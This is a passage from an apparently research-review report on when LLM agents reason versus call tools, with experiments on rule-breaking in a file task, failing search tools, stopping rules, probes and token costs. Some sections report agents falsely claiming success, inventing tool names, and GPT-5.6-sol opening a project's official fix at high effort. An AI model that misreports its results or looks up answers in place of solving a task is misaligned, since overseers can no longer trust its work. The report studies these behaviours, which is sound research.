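| Log files archived per episode | 0.82 | 1.36–1.43 | 1.10 | 1.21–1.28 |
| Episodes completed correctly | 44% | 74–76% | 35% | 53–65% |

Qwen3-8B checked a file's status 2.96 times per episode in direct mode and 1.51 to 1.65 times in reasoning mode, so a failure to check doesn't explain why the direct agents broke the rule. The model acted more to find things out when it couldn't think, as substitution predicts.

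Every episode lasted seven or eight turns, so the total number of commands could hardly change. The experiment shows that thinking changed how the model used its turns, but it doesn't show that the model needed fewer.

### How much of the drop comes from thinking

Two agents that start from the same position soon end up in different positions. For example, an agent that leaves files unmoved has more left to check later. To remove this effect, the researchers saved 400 decision points for each model and had the model choose the next command from the same history in both modes.

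| Model and what it could see of its earlier turns | Checks, direct | Checks, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, commands only | 152 | 128 |
| Qwen3-8B, commands and all earlier reasoning | 106 | 111 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, commands only | 175 | 114 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, commands and all earlier reasoning | 178 | 162 |

When the models could see only their past commands, thinking reduced checks by 16% for Qwen3-8B and 35% for Qwen3.5-9B. The 16% drop is much smaller than Qwen3-8B's drop of almost half over whole episodes. When the models could also see their earlier reasoning, thinking still had little effect on how often Qwen3-8B checked.

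Another test looked at the moment just after a flip, when the fact in question has become uncertain. With only its commands in view, Qwen3-8B checked the flipped file in 59 of 150 cases in direct mode and 33 in reasoning mode, while Qwen3.5-9B checked about equally often in both modes (37 and 36). When Qwen3.5-9B could also see short notes from its earlier replies, it checked more often in reasoning mode (58 cases) than in direct mode (42). Both responses to thinking are reasonable. Qwen3-8B substituted thinking for checking by working the answer out, while Qwen3.5-9B seems to have identified the need to check.

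### Knowing the facts is not enough

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock status and location. On 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B then checked a file 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. This is strong evidence that most of its checks were attempts to learn the files' current state.

But the model still broke the rule 32 times with the table, often by moving a file that the table listed as locked, compared with 21 times without the table. The share of attempts that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, but the model made many more attempts. When it used its own reasoning, it broke the rule only 3 times, or in 6% of attempts.

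Reasoning must therefore do more than supply facts. In the full episodes, 112 of the direct Qwen3-8B agent's rule-breaking commands targeted log files. In 106 of those cases, the file's last stated status was "locked" and had not flipped since. The model had the right information in its context but didn't apply it, so another check would probably not have helped. This is closer to low yield than to substitution, because the direct agent made more checks and got less out of them.

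Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found a similar gap in systems that choose an action without writing any reasoning. They asked each system factual questions about a situation and, separately, what to do next. When the five most accurate of these systems chose a wrong action, they had still answered every factual question about the situation correctly 73% to 81% of the time. A reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the right action more often (88% against 81% for the best system without reasoning), but it had also answered every factual question correctly in 85% of the situations where it chose a wrong action. The comparison is between different systems rather than one model with and without reasoning, so it can't isolate the effect of thinking.

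Extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps in the file task. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with the same number of dots, the model still broke the rule in 47% of attempts. They also built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. The model acted on the conclusion of the swapped reasoning even when the history contradicted it. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was actually unlocked (45 pairs).

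### How long a thought remains useful

An agent that doesn't think before an action may still be relying on an earlier plan. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted the reasoning after a certain turn and tested whether the model would still choose the same actions. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others supported several. The researchers then trained the model to skip reasoning that it didn't need. Compared with standard training, this cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks, with similar success rates. Using few reasoning tokens per round can therefore be a sign of good planning.

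A model's earlier reasoning also matters less when it thinks again before acting. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* reports a test in which researchers deleted all of Kimi-K3's earlier reasoning and had it continue. Its next action changed detectably in only 25.0% of turns on software repair tasks and 37.9% on general tool-use tasks.

Earlier reasoning is most useful to an agent that can't think before acting, as long as nothing changes. In the file task, keeping all earlier reasoning in view cut the direct agents' rule-breaking from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B, partly because they attempted fewer moves. But a note that a file is unlocked becomes misleading when someone locks the file. In 75 such cases, the direct agents moved the newly locked file 31 times (Qwen3-8B) and 17 times (Qwen3.5-9B). When they thought first, the counts fell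 to 21 and 1. Qwen3-8B's remaining errors all involved files whose lock status had already changed earlier in the job, and its reasoning often failed to distinguish the new change from the old one. In a rerun, numbering the announcements of these changes halved the errors from 26 to 13, but it didn't clearly help when the model acted directly.

### When thinking prevents a useless action

In the file task, a check always returned a true answer. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied a case where further action couldn't help. A model supervised a simulated laboratory process and had to accept a sample, reject it, or continue by measuring or adjusting it again. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting earned nothing. If a sample has probability p of being good, accepting it earns 2p − 1 points on average,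 so the model should accept whenever p is above one half.

The researchers could calculate p exactly from the measurements. They scored each answer by its decision loss, which is how much less it was worth on average than the best available answer. For example, when p is 0.9, rejecting the sample has a decision loss of 0.8.

In all 1,200 cases, too little time remained for any more work. The prompt gave the duration of each action and the cutoff time, but the model had to work out that no further action would fit. If it asked to continue, it earned the same as for a rejection, minus a tiny penalty. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered as follows.

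| Haiku's answer | Best answer | Cases without thinking | Cases with thinking | Loss without thinking | Loss with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Accept | 265 | 56 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Continue | Reject | 767 | 441 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Accept | Reject | 94 | 13 | 0.078 | 0.005 |
| Reject | Accept | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Best answer | Same | 74 | 668 | 0 | 0 |

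Thinking cut Haiku's total loss from 0.268 to 0.057, and about 70% of the improvement came from Haiku asking to continue less often when it should have accepted. Haiku asked for more work in 86% of cases without thinking and 41% with thinking. This is a large causal effect on how often a model tries to act, although Barazandeh and colleagues broke the results down by answer only after seeing them.

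Thinking mostly let Haiku see that acting was pointless. It didn't quite substitute for acting, because the requested measurements could never have taken place and so gave no information that thinking could replace. Low effort was enough, since raising it to medium or high brought no detectable improvement. Each case involved only one decision, so the experiment can't show how many calls Haiku would have avoided over a longer task.

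### When thinking takes too long

Barazandeh and colleagues then set a deadline for the model's answers. If an answer was late, the system rejected the sample as a precaution. The model could now only accept or reject a sample, so it could no longer request impossible work.

With 60 seconds to answer, Haiku earned 0.123 more per decision when it thought first than when it answered directly. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, it earned only 0.005 more. Haiku took a median of 2.06 seconds to answer when it thought first and 0.88 seconds when it didn't, so only 54.5% of its answers arrived in time when it thought first, compared with 98.8% when it answered directly.

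Only about half the answers were lost, but the benefit almost disappeared because the late answers were the valuable ones. In a separate set of 1,200 decisions, Haiku's thinking answers gained an average of 0.161 over rejecting the sample, and 45% arrived within 2.1 seconds. If those timely answers had been as valuable as the average, the gain would have been 0.073 per decision. They gained only 0.051 each, so the actual gain was 0.023 per decision, less than half the 0.049 from direct answers.

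Although thinking was on, 96% of the answers that arrived in time contained none. Haiku could vary how much it thought, and it answered easy cases immediately. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.526 on average, but none arrived in time. On 300 further decisions, late answers were again worth more, but the direct answers were no longer better overall.

Stronger models also slowed down on hard decisions, much as able people did on hard matrix problems. Claude Opus 5.5's median time to answer rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones, and it got 88% of the hard ones right. Haiku and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without thinking, took about a second on both and got 17% to 28% of the hard ones right. An agent that acts quickly may therefore be responding sensibly to a short deadline, but it will make more mistakes, mainly on hard cases.

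### A little reasoning and a lot of reasoning

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on complete tasks at different reasoning efforts. For each model, they compared the number of rounds across effort settings, using only the tasks it solved at every setting.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 rounds with reasoning off and 5.4 at low reasoning effort. This is the clearest sign that thinking can reduce how much a model acts in total, because the model was free to stop whenever it had finished. The difference is also much larger than in any of the TAE-Bench comparisons between models.

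GPT-5.6-sol, by contrast, took more rounds at higher effort. On software problems from SWE-Bench Pro, it averaged 14.7 rounds at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high effort. The additional work included verification, which increased with effort in all eight models that Sun and colleagues studied. It also included looking for the answer in the project's history, which contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol opened that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort.

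The two results come from different models and different ranges of effort, and Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so the results don't establish that a little thinking saves calls and a lot adds them. The direction of the effect also varies between tasks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 went from low to high effort, its turns rose from 9 to 20 for building business software but fell from 65 to 46 for building a drawing engine, with full marks every time.

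When thinking replaces a tool call, the result can be worse. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a planning agent sometimes did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the same agent without reasoning used the code tool and got it right. In other cases, reasoning led the agent to search for confirmation of an assumption it had already made instead of searching for the answer.

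Thinking can also make a model choose tools less accurately. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three Qwen models on picking the right tools from a large collection, using a score that falls when a model picks wrong tools or misses right ones. Turning thinking on lowered the overall score of all three models. Qwen3.6-27B's score fell the most, from 0.461 to 0.268. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning made the models look for functions the task didn't need.

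### When a tool goes wrong

If thinking makes an agent more careful, it should also help the agent notice when a tool call goes wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong: it timed out, the tool was missing, a parameter had been renamed, or the tool returned a wrong value that looked normal, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

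Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error and 58.8% of cases with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. Kraishan compared reasoning models with models from the same family that answered without extended reasoning. The table shows the difference in percentage points, which is negative where the reasoning model scored lower.

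| Pair | Noticed the fault | Changed its next action | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 thinking and instruct versions | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The overall differences in noticing and in changing the next action are too large to be chance, but the difference in recovery could be. These results seem to contradict the idea that a model will act less hastily if it thinks.

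The way noticing was measured makes the result less damaging than it looks. Another language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had noticed a fault, so an agent that noticed a fault but worked around it without saying so was counted as not noticing. The model agreed with a human on 86% of the cases that both judged.

"Changed its next action" is also ambiguous. It covers any call that differs from the one that went wrong, so an agent that missed a fault, accepted a false value and went on to the next step would count as having changed its action. Repeating the same call after a timeout would not count, even though it was a good response because every fault occurred only once.

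Only the Claude pair comes close to switching thinking on and off in one model, and its results are uncertain. The drop in noticing was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan analyzed all the Claude runs with faults instead of matched pairs, and the change in next actions could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. Recovery was also hard to measure, because even two runs without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

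*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, points the other way. The thinking model falsely reported success in 21.7% of 309 cases, against 33.0% for its non-thinking counterpart. The non-thinking model also invented tool names 97 times, all in two tasks, while the thinking model never did. False reports of success are a more direct measure of carelessness than whether an agent comments on an error.

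Asking a model to be careful doesn't have the same effect as either mode. Kraishan told Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. It noticed faults at nearly the same rate as it did without the instruction, with or without thinking.

### Whether thinking matters more for smaller models

These experiments support the idea that substitution is a causal effect in some tasks. The effect is clearest when a model can work out a missing fact from its context, as in the file system. GPT-5.6-luna's shorter runs suggest that it can be large. It is much weaker when the fact lies outside the context or when more thinking prompts more verification. The experiments don't show that small models depend on substitution more than large ones do.

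The best evidence on model size comes from the file task, which the researchers also ran with smaller and larger Qwen3 models. The table shows how much thinking reduced the share of attempts that broke the lock rule.

| Parameters | Reduction in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 26.4 | 10.2 to 42.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.7 | 7.8 to 24.0 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 15.4 to 25.3 |
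| 8 billion | 20.5 | 17.0 to 24.1 |
| 14 billion | 11.5 | 7.8 to 15.3 |

Thinking helped at every size, but it helped the 14-billion-parameter model less than the 8-billion one. Among models smaller than 8 billion, the benefit shows no steady trend with size. The estimate for the smallest model is very uncertain because that model rarely tried to move a file. Thinking didn't help it complete more tasks.

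Without thinking, rule-breaking falls gradually as models get larger, so larger models have less to gain from thinking. With thinking, performance improves sharply between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the smallest models seem unable to reason through the task well. Reasoning is longest at 4 billion. A model may therefore gain most from thinking when it is large enough to reason usefully but too small to do well without it.

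The laboratory decisions fit the upper half of that pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a more expensive line than Haiku, had a decision loss of 0.062 without thinking, close to Haiku's loss with thinking on a different set of cases. Thinking lowered Sonnet's loss to 0.047, a change small enough to be due to chance. Sonnet may have had little room to improve. We also can't tell either model's size from Anthropic's prices.

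Both comparisons concern the quality of decisions, but the claim that smaller models use tool calls in place of thought is about the number of calls. The comparison of Qwen3 sizes covers rule-breaking, attempts, reasoning length and task success, but not status checks. A direct test would repeat it without the eight-turn limit and count status checks at each size with thinking on and off. If the claim is right, the smaller models' checks should fall the most when thinking is turned on.

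## Whether agents act on what they know about when to call and when to stop

In the file task, Qwen3-8B often moved files that its context listed as locked. An agent could similarly fail to act on what it knows when deciding whether to search again. It might correctly judge that its searches are finding nothing useful but keep searching because that judgment doesn't lead it to stop.

Substitution, low yield and early commitment don't cover this case. In the drift-diffusion model, such an agent would gain evidence at a normal rate but have no working boundary, so no amount of evidence would make it decide.

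### A search tool that fails on purpose

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap using questions that require facts from two passages. Each question came with ten passages, including the two with those facts. The agent could search the passages, look up a keyword or give its answer, and it could take up to eight actions in total.

The researchers controlled when the tool worked. In one condition it never failed, and in another it always returned a passage from an unrelated question. In three others it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in the last it broke down from the third result on. An agent that gave up at the first useless result would miss the facts whenever the tool recovered, while one that never gave up would waste all its actions if the tool never recovered.

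To find out whether the agent judged each result useful or useless, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy. The agent never saw the question or the answer, so they couldn't affect what it did next.

Every model with recorded judgments labeled the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Four of the models labeled a passage with the needed facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first found it, so they weren't rejecting everything.

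Yet most of the agents kept searching. With a tool that always failed, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 of 300 questions. When it was free to keep searching, it answered only one of those 284. When the harness forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right from memory.

Two of the three models tested usually kept searching even when their own estimates favored answering. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chances of success if it continued and if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443, so overestimating the value of another search can't explain much of these two models' searching. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the value of continuing.

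### Stopping on evidence or by the clock

An agent that answers after many failures may not be responding to them. If a tool fails from the start, failures accumulate with every step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action will seem to be reacting to a long run of failures.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one run it judged all five useless, and in another it judged only the second one useful. An agent that responds to consecutive failures should answer more often in the first run, where the latest streak of useless results is five long instead of three. If it answers in 40% of cases like the first and 10% of cases like the second, the contrast is +0.30. An agent that decides when to stop based only on the step number scores zero, because both decisions come at the same step.

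The four open models all scored slightly below zero, from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative score is ambiguous, since an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. The researchers therefore also estimated how each additional useless result changed the chance of answering, holding earlier useful results constant. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the chance fell by only 1 to 2 percentage points per useless result.

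These agents might still have a boundary that is too high to reach in eight actions. The contrast couldn't detect a boundary of seven useless results, for example. But when the researchers allowed 16 actions with a failing tool, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 16 of 300 questions, and Qwen3-8B only 13. A boundary of ten useless results would have produced far more answers.

### Whether larger models stop better

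The table shows what happened when the tool always failed.

| Model | Answered unaided after five useless results | Right answers, unaided | Right answers, forced after five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 2.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 0% | 38.0% |
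| Claude Sonnet 5 | not recorded | 40.0% | 51.0% |

Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but was only slightly more likely to stop. Haiku could answer many more questions from memory than either but was no better at stopping. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly based its stopping on the evidence without being prompted, with a contrast of +0.12. That figure comes from only 100 questions and depends on when the tool failed, because the researchers hadn't saved most of Sonnet's judgments. Even Sonnet used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the harness would have forced an answer.

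Training a model to search didn't solve the problem either. Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on similar questions. When its tool was failing, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45%.

The models differed much more in another test, where the agent also had a backup search tool that always worked but that the prompt described as slower and more expensive. By the fourth action, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup on 95% of questions with a failing main tool, Qwen3-8B on 73%, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. The two Qwen3 models usually switched after the first useless result. They can evidently act on a failure, so part of their trouble in the main test may be that they tend not to answer without evidence.

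### Telling an agent to stop and making it stop

The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that a missing answer counted as wrong, so it gave the agent no indication that more searching could do harm. When the researchers added both facts and a countdown, the 7–8B models did answer, but 51–79% of their answers to questions with a failing tool came at the last possible action.

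When the limit was doubled, they typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, which shows that they were following the deadline. The two Qwen models of this size made 61–71% more calls but did not succeed more often. Qwen3-32B depended less on the deadline, typically answering at the seventh action instead of the sixth, but it still made 46% more calls.

The researchers also added a stopping rule to the prompt, telling the agent to answer from its own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of what they had judged. The 7–8B models still didn't stop based on the evidence when the prompt showed them a running total of useless results, so the problem wasn't just that they lost count.

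The harness can apply the same rule itself. It counts the judgments, and after the fifth useless result in a row it removes the search tools for one turn, so the agent can only answer. Unlike a written rule, this does not rely on the model to notice that the condition holds and act on it, which is the step that was failing.

Under the enforced rule, the contrast rose to between +0.33 and +0.40, but the rule's design guaranteed a rise. Average success across the six conditions, a more informative measure, rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. Sonnet's gain of 2 points could be chance. The typical answer came at the same action whether the limit was 8 or 16. On a subset of 200 questions, the written rule raised Haiku's success by 4 points and the enforced rule raised it by 9.

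Some of this gain comes from making the agent answer at some point. The researchers also ran the rule on random judgments that labeled results "useless" as often as the model did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rule with the model's own judgments beat no rule by 6.4 points but beat the rule with random judgments by only 2.9. A crude program that checked whether a result shared enough words with the question worked about as well as the models' own judgments.

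The limit of five failures also suited this test, in which the search tool recovered after at most three. When the tool recovered after five, the rule made the agent give up just before the tool started working, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7%.

A model can sometimes score high without basing its decision to stop on the evidence. When the prompt deducted 0.05 points per call and awarded 1 point for a right answer, Haiku answered 98.5% of the questions where the tool was failing, regardless of the evidence. It averaged 66.3% across the six conditions, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule, although the 66.3% comes from newer runs, which benefited from changes to how the harness handled badly formatted replies.

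Thinking first affected when the agents stopped calling tools, but it didn't make them base that decision on the evidence. With a tool that always failed, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when it thought first and 11% when it didn't. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions with thinking, compared with 2% without. Thinking therefore avoided many calls, partly because it made the model answer too early. Even so, thinking raised the model's average success over the four conditions tested from 46.4% to 54.0%.

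### Knowing whether a tool is needed at all

The same gap can appear before the first call. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,250 tasks of 15 kinds, including arithmetic, factual questions and predicting a program's output. Each kind had easy, medium and hard versions. Without tools, the models solved an average of about 69% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones. These averages also include a smaller set of tasks that required several steps.

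| Model | Calls | Accuracy | Calls with steering | Accuracy with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 | 88.2% | 2,128 | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 | 89.2% | 1,309 | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 93.7% | 1,227 | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 | 94.1% | 1,155 | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 | 79.5% | 2,381 | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 83.1% | 2,871 | 88.3% |

Large models also made unnecessary calls, sometimes more than small ones. On the 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Among the Qwen models, the smallest made the most calls overall, but from 4 billion parameters upward the number rose with size. These totals include failed runs, which is less of a problem than usual because most tasks need only one or two calls.

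Prompting a model to use tools "only if necessary" did little to reduce calls. Telling Qwen3-14B that tools were expensive cut its calls by 54%, but also lowered its accuracy from 93.7% to 77.3%, because it skipped calls it needed.

Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked better for some than for others. Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, so reasoning could replace many of its calls. Qwen3-4B made 52% fewer calls and lost 5.8 points. The two Llama models almost stopped calling tools, but only because they described the call without producing a valid request. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

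Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. The probe used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, before it writes anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model.

They steered the model by starting its reply with a statement, chosen using the probe, that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing almost 10 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.

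Developers can set the probe's cutoff, and a higher cutoff requires stronger signs that a tool is needed before the model is steered toward one. When the researchers raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-14B's tool calls fell from 2,128 to 347 and its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 66.0%.

It is less clear that the models "know" when they need a tool. The probe may detect surface features of a task, such as how long the numbers are, and Sun and colleagues say they haven't ruled this out. When they applied the probe without retraining to six sets of ordinary search questions, it ranked pairs correctly only 67–80% of the time.

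Asking the models directly gives better evidence that they have usable knowledge. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and steered it according to its answer. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. The model could therefore report much of the information. The training method tested didn't make it act on that information. After training on 6,000 examples of when to call and when to answer directly, the model made slightly more calls than before.

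### Learned rules for ending a thought or passing it on

Developers can also train a separate system to decide when an agent has thought enough. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter model read a larger model's reasoning in chunks of 16 tokens. After each chunk, a small network trained on top of the smaller model decided whether to let the reasoning continue or request an action.

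The network learned from recorded reasoning in which the researchers had tested what the model would do if it stopped after each chunk. Stopping after t chunks earned

γᵗ if the action matched the one chosen after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise

where γ is slightly below 1, so waiting lowers the reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 and stopping now would produce the same action 80% of the time. Ten more chunks multiply the reward by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a match above 88.5%. The developer can lower γ to make the agent stop sooner, which is like lowering a boundary.

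On WebShop, a simulated online store, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 43.0% of the time with full reasoning and 42.8% with the learned rule, which used 42% fewer reasoning tokens. With a fixed limit that used nearly as many tokens as the learned rule, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. The learned rule did not beat a fixed limit on ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks carried out through text commands. It succeeded 49.2% of the time with about 21,700 tokens per task, while a fixed limit reached 50.1% with about 12,600.

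The rule learns to reproduce the action that full reasoning would have led to, so it can't reliably correct a bad one. A second rule can pass doubtful actions to a more capable model. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a probe ends the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model when the intended action seems to have settled. The system then measures the model's uncertainty as

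U = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

where L is the number of tokens in the action and each p is the probability the model gave to one of them. If U is above a threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. For arithmetic problems the threshold was 0.088, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 92% per token.

| | Arithmetic: correct | Reasoning tokens | Programming: correct | Reasoning tokens |
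| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, full reasoning | 85.2% | 173 | 71.9% | 1,183 |
| Small model, shortened reasoning | 85.2% | 18 | 62.0% | 422 |
| Shortened, doubtful answers passed on | 89.0% | 18 | 71.4% | 422 |
| Larger model for everything | 90.6% | – | 81.0% | – |

The system passed about 26% of the arithmetic problems and 35% of the programming problems to the larger model. The token counts leave out the larger model's reasoning, so they overstate the total saving. At the chosen setting, the arithmetic probe stopped after about a tenth of the reasoning, but in a sample of problems the answer typically became stable only after 91% of it. Much of the system's performance therefore depended on the second rule.

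Farzaneh and Simeone argue that long reasoning can make a small model overconfident, so that it passes on too few problems. At the same uncertainty threshold, the model passed on 8% of the arithmetic problems after full reasoning and 26% after shortened reasoning. Its own accuracy was the same in both cases, so the extra reasoning seems only to have made it more confident.

Another way to test whether agents substitute actions for reasoning is to shorten their reasoning, which should make them act more. Farzaneh and Simeone found that less reasoning per step did lead to longer runs in a multi-step search task.

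Cutting reasoning only slightly increased the number of decisions in tests by Oh and Lee. Their token counts imply that Qwen3.8-27B made about 8.3 decisions per WebShop task with full reasoning and 8.7 under a tight fixed limit that cut reasoning per decision by 80%. On ScienceWorld, a similar cut raised the number from about 27 to 30. The extra decisions didn't make up for the lost reasoning, and success fell from 43.0% to 32.8% on WebShop and from 52.1% to 46.5% on ScienceWorld.

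## What the extra calls cost

Each extra round makes the model process its whole context again, so the total number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of rounds. A small model can still be cheaper, because its price per token is often low enough to make up for extra calls and failures. That advantage can disappear on hard tasks, or when somebody has to check the answers.

### Why tokens grow faster than rounds

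Suppose an agent starts with P tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task materials, and each round adds d tokens of model output and tool results. The model reads P tokens in the first round, P + d in the second, P + 2d in the third, and so on. Over n rounds it reads

nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

With P = 10,000 and d = 1,500, the model reads 192,500 tokens in a run of 11 rounds and 307,500 in a run of 15, which is 60% more tokens for 36% more rounds. In very long runs, the second term makes up most of the total, so doubling the number of rounds almost quadruples the tokens read.

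The TAE-Bench records show similar growth. Liu and colleagues estimated how each model's token use rose with the number of rounds across all 191 tasks. For the median model, tokens grew with the 1.67th power of rounds, so a run with twice as many rounds used about 3.2 times as many tokens. In the formula, the power is about 1.5 between 11 and 15 rounds and approaches 2 in longer runs. This comparison isn't a strict test of the formula, because tasks that take more rounds may also involve longer documents.

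For all 27 models, the number of rounds predicted token use better than the number of calls did. This matters for models that send many calls at once, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, because call counts can make their token use look higher than it is. On the tasks that both solved, Terra made more calls than GPT-6 Astra but used about 65,000 fewer tokens per task.

### What caching changes

The model has already processed most of what an agent reads. Providers can store that work in a cache and charge much less when the same text comes up again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the standard input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs 10% of the standard price on most of its models and 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

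In the example above, a run of n rounds contains only P + (n − 1)d tokens of new text, and the rest is repeated. The last two rows of the table convert the bill, excluding the charge for the model's output, into the number of tokens that would cost the same at the standard input price.

| | 11 rounds | 15 rounds | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens read | 192,500 | 307,500 | 60% |
| New text | 25,000 | 31,000 | 24% |
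| Repeated text | 167,500 | 276,500 | 65% |
| Bill with repeats at 10% | 48,000 | 66,400 | 38% |
| Bill with repeats at 5% | 39,625 | 52,575 | 33% |

Caching cuts the bill by about three-quarters or more, and at these lengths it keeps the bill growing roughly in line with the number of rounds. In long runs, the bill again grows faster than the number of rounds, because repeated text costs more in total than new text even at a tenth of the price. At that price, going from 50 rounds to 100 would still triple the bill.

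Caching also reduces the savings from shortening an agent's instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, gave agents written guidance for 40 tasks, in full or cut by up to 54%. With the small model they tested, each task cost $0.0062 with the full guidance and $0.0066 to $0.0075 with the shortened versions. The guidance was a small part of what the agent read, and the provider charged the cached rate for 95% of all input.

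### Haiku against Opus

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both solved 118 of the TAE-Bench tasks. On those tasks, Haiku averaged 32% more rounds than Opus (15.18 against 11.46) but used 94% more tokens (839,210 against 433,533). The extra rounds probably don't explain the whole gap in tokens. Even if tokens grew with the square of rounds, 32% more rounds would mean only about 75% more tokens, so Haiku probably also added more text to its context in each round.

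Haiku is therefore cheaper on these tasks only if its average price per token is below about 52% of Opus's. The ratio of their average prices differs from the ratio of their list prices because the two models have different cache discounts. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read Opus's cache, which is 5% of the standard input price and so implies a standard price of $4. Haiku has no special rate, so its cached text costs 10% of its standard price.

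Suppose 95% of the tokens are cached repeats and 5% are new text that the provider stores, and ignore output. Opus then costs

0.95 × $0.20 + 0.05 × 1.25 × $4 = $0.44 per million tokens

If Haiku's standard input price is h, its average is

0.95 × 0.1h + 0.05 × 1.25h = 0.1575h

Haiku is cheaper than Opus only if its price, h, is below about $1.44 per million tokens, or 36% of Opus's price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a standard price of $2 and used less than half as many tokens as Haiku on 95 shared tasks, so h would have to be below about $0.65 for Haiku to be cheaper than Sonnet.

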